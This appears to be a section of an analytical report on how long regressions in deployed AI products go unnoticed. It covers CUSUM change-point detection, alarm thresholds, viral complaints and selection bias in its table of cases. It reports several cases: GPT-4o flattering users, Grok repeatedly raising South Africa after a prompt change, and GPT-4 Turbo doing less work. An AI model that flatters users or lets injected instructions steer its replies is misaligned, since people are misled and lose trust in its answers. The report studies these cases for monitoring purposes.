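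Vague symptoms can hide even severe faults. In October 2025 users told the Codex team that tasks were taking much longer than expected. Tibo said the team checked response times and found they had improved. But the fault that johnzfitch later traced was live throughout that month. It slowed programs that Codex launched on users' machines, which the response times of OpenAI's servers would not show. He reports that some work meant for graphics chips became 100 to 300 times slower, and in its release notes OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold. The complaint that "Codex feels slow" has too many possible causes to have pointed to this fault.

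### Watching without a start date

The formula assumes that someone begins counting on the day the fault begins. Usually nobody knows that day, and including months of normal operation in the count dilutes the excess. Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models by tracking a number that summarises the system's behaviour, with the aim of detecting a shift as soon as possible while limiting false alarms.

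The paper refers to work that Page published in 1954, the origin of a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". CUSUM keeps a running score:

score today = the larger of 0 and (score yesterday + today's complaints − reference value).

The reference value is usually halfway between the normal level and the level to be detected. In an invented example where the normal level is 400 and a fault adds 40, the reference value would be 420. The fault starts on day 3, and the developer investigates when the score passes 60.

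| Day | Complaints | Difference from 420 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 405 | −15 | 0 |
| 2 | 391 | −29 | 0 |
| 3 | 446 | +26 | 26 |
| 4 | 429 | +9 | 35 |
| 5 | 452 | +32 | 67 |

Because the score never falls below zero, a long normal period can't cancel out a recent rise. With these settings, and the same assumption of independent complaints, a standard approximation gives an average wait of just under four days for a real fault and a false alarm about once in five years. A CUSUM doesn't need a start date, but with the same rate of false alarms it would still take about 11 months to detect a fault that adds only two complaints a day.

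An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* points out that the shift may come from users' prompts, the tools connected to the model, its refusal rules or the model itself.

The threshold matters more when more systems are monitored, because each adds chances for a false alarm. With one check a day on each of their 189 services and a threshold of three standard deviations, Chauvin and colleagues could have expected a false alarm about every four days, so it made sense for them to require 12 standard deviations. Their measurements can jump by that much as soon as a provider swaps a model. Complaints build up slowly, so a higher threshold delays detection; in the complaint formula, raising z from 3 to 12 would lengthen the wait for the larger fault from 2.25 days to 36.

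Reducing the noise shortens the wait without adding false alarms. A Hacker News commenter who said they co-authored the SWE-bench benchmark suggested that MarginLab's tracker run 300 tasks five or ten times a day, instead of 50 tasks once. That would cost at least 30 times as much, but it would also give at least 30 times as many results, so a drop that now takes ten days to detect could show within one.

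The same commenter thought that overloaded servers might cause some of the tracker's variation. Others replied that if busy servers make Claude worse, they want a tracker to measure that. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of load. Even so, the exchange shows that people must agree on what counts as noise before they can correct for it.

### Other factors in the table

The layer that changed, such as the weights or the system prompt, doesn't reliably predict how soon people notice a regression. Retraining caused both flattery that users spotted in a day or two and references to goblins that took months to notice. The layer matters more for how quickly a fault is fixed. Every system-prompt fault whose duration is known ended within about four days, probably because engineers can restore the old text quickly once they decide to.

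#### Public answers

In all three episodes in which Grok's text replies went wrong in public, users reported the fault within about two days. In July, the Grok account thanked "the millions of users on X" for letting xAI identify problems quickly (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). But in a later statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI wrote that it had itself "observed undesired responses" that morning, so it is unclear who raised the alarm inside the company.

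Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery in private chats about as quickly as faults in public replies, so public visibility can't fully explain fast detection. In these cases, a stranger could see the fault in a single answer. In February 2025, users could read the offending instruction in Grok's prompt, so they didn't need an odd answer to find the fault.

#### Ease of repetition

While Grok was still bringing up South Africa, CNBC (2025) questioned it from several X accounts and got the same kind of reply, which ruled out one user having tricked the bot or edited a screenshot. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported xAI's admission by 9:50 PM Pacific time the next day, less than 43 hours after the change.

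Codex's missing settings are better evidence, because that fault was hard to reproduce until a user, johnzfitch, supplied a short test. It had gone untraced for 99 days, but OpenAI merged a fix the day after receiving the test. By contrast, Anthropic's engineers never reproduced the wrong-candidates fault on Sonnet 4.

#### A known release date

When an update's date is published, people know which answers to compare, though this doesn't help much if nobody has kept an old answer. On 26 April 2025, The Decoder reported the GPT-4o update and Altman's admission that the model "glazes too much" in the same article. Goblin complaints appeared within days of GPT-5.4's release. OpenAI had also announced GPT-4 Turbo publicly, but the first dated complaint about its laziness came 22 days later.

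Dates can also suggest the wrong cause. The long audit of Claude Code attributed the regression to the hidden reasoning instead of the effort setting, which Anthropic had lowered that same week. Even Anthropic, which had a full list of its changes, had no clear way in 2025 to connect complaints to particular changes.

#### Overlapping faults

Overlapping faults should make it easier to see that something is wrong. Against a background of 400 complaints a day, a fault that adds 20 a day takes nine days to stand out, while two such faults together take 2.25 days. Anthropic opened its 2025 investigation in late August, when more faults were active than at any other time that month, which is at least consistent with this.

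But the causes get harder to find. If one fault ends as another begins, the number of complaints may stay level, and engineers may conclude that their repair failed. In April 2026 Anthropic made two repairs to Claude Code and introduced a new fault, all within ten days, so anyone watching only total complaints would have had little time to see either repair help.

#### Whether users mind

If a fault pleases the people it affects, s can be close to zero even when the fault appears in every conversation. Some users found the goblins charming, the people who wrote to Altman in March 2025 described wonderful conversations, and many testers had liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

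This is probably the most worrying factor, because a developer can't overcome it by collecting more complaints. Someone has to look for the harm, as the reporters who posed as teenagers did. Even a regression that users dislike isn't always detected quickly. Nobody liked Codex's missing settings, but the problem lasted more than three months.

### When complaints copy one another

The complaint formula treats every complaint as a separate piece of evidence. On social media, one popular post can prompt dozens of others, some from people who had noticed nothing until they read it. If complaints arrive in groups of m, the variance is m times as large and the formula becomes

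t = mz²b/s².

With groups of ten, the larger fault in the earlier example would take 22.5 days to stand out instead of 2.25.

A developer who assumes that complaints are independent will get false alarms. With 400 independent complaints a day, the daily standard deviation is 20. If a post persuades 100 more people to repeat a rumour, complaints rise five standard deviations above average, which should almost never happen by chance. The theory that ChatGPT did less work in December spread this way, and others could not reproduce the test behind it.

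But a viral post can also reveal a real fault sooner. It may reach people who had the same trouble and blamed themselves, so that a larger share of affected users report it. New transcripts, unlike the number of likes or replies, help distinguish these people from those repeating a rumour, especially if the transcripts date from before the post or show details it did not mention. A few such transcripts can be stronger evidence of a fault than a large rise in the total number of complaints.

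### Regressions missing from the table

Eleven usable noticing delays are too few to separate factors that tend to occur together. For example, Grok's worst replies were public, absurd and easy to repeat, so it is unclear how much each of these affected how quickly people noticed them. All the cases come from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Other companies may have had fewer regressions or published less about them.

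The developers supplied most of the start dates, and the choice of date sometimes changes the result a good deal, as with Grok in July. Developers also decide which faults to explain. They have more reason to publish a postmortem when thousands of customers are already angry than when nobody has noticed.

The table includes only regressions that someone has noticed, so it over-represents those noticed quickly. Suppose developers introduce ten regressions a year that users notice within a week, and ten that take three years to notice. After four years, observers would know about nearly all 40 of the fast ones but only the ten slow ones from the first year. Fast regressions would then make up four-fifths of the known cases, but only half of all regressions. Any that nobody ever notices would never enter the table.

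There is some evidence that many changes pass without public comment. None of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found appears in the table. Some may have been harmless or even improvements, so 37 is not a count of unreported regressions.

Researchers may instead have missed earlier complaints, which would make some of the table's delays in noticing regressions too long. But correcting this error could only shorten the delays already listed, whereas regressions missing from the table could have lasted for years. The typical delays shown here are therefore probably too short.
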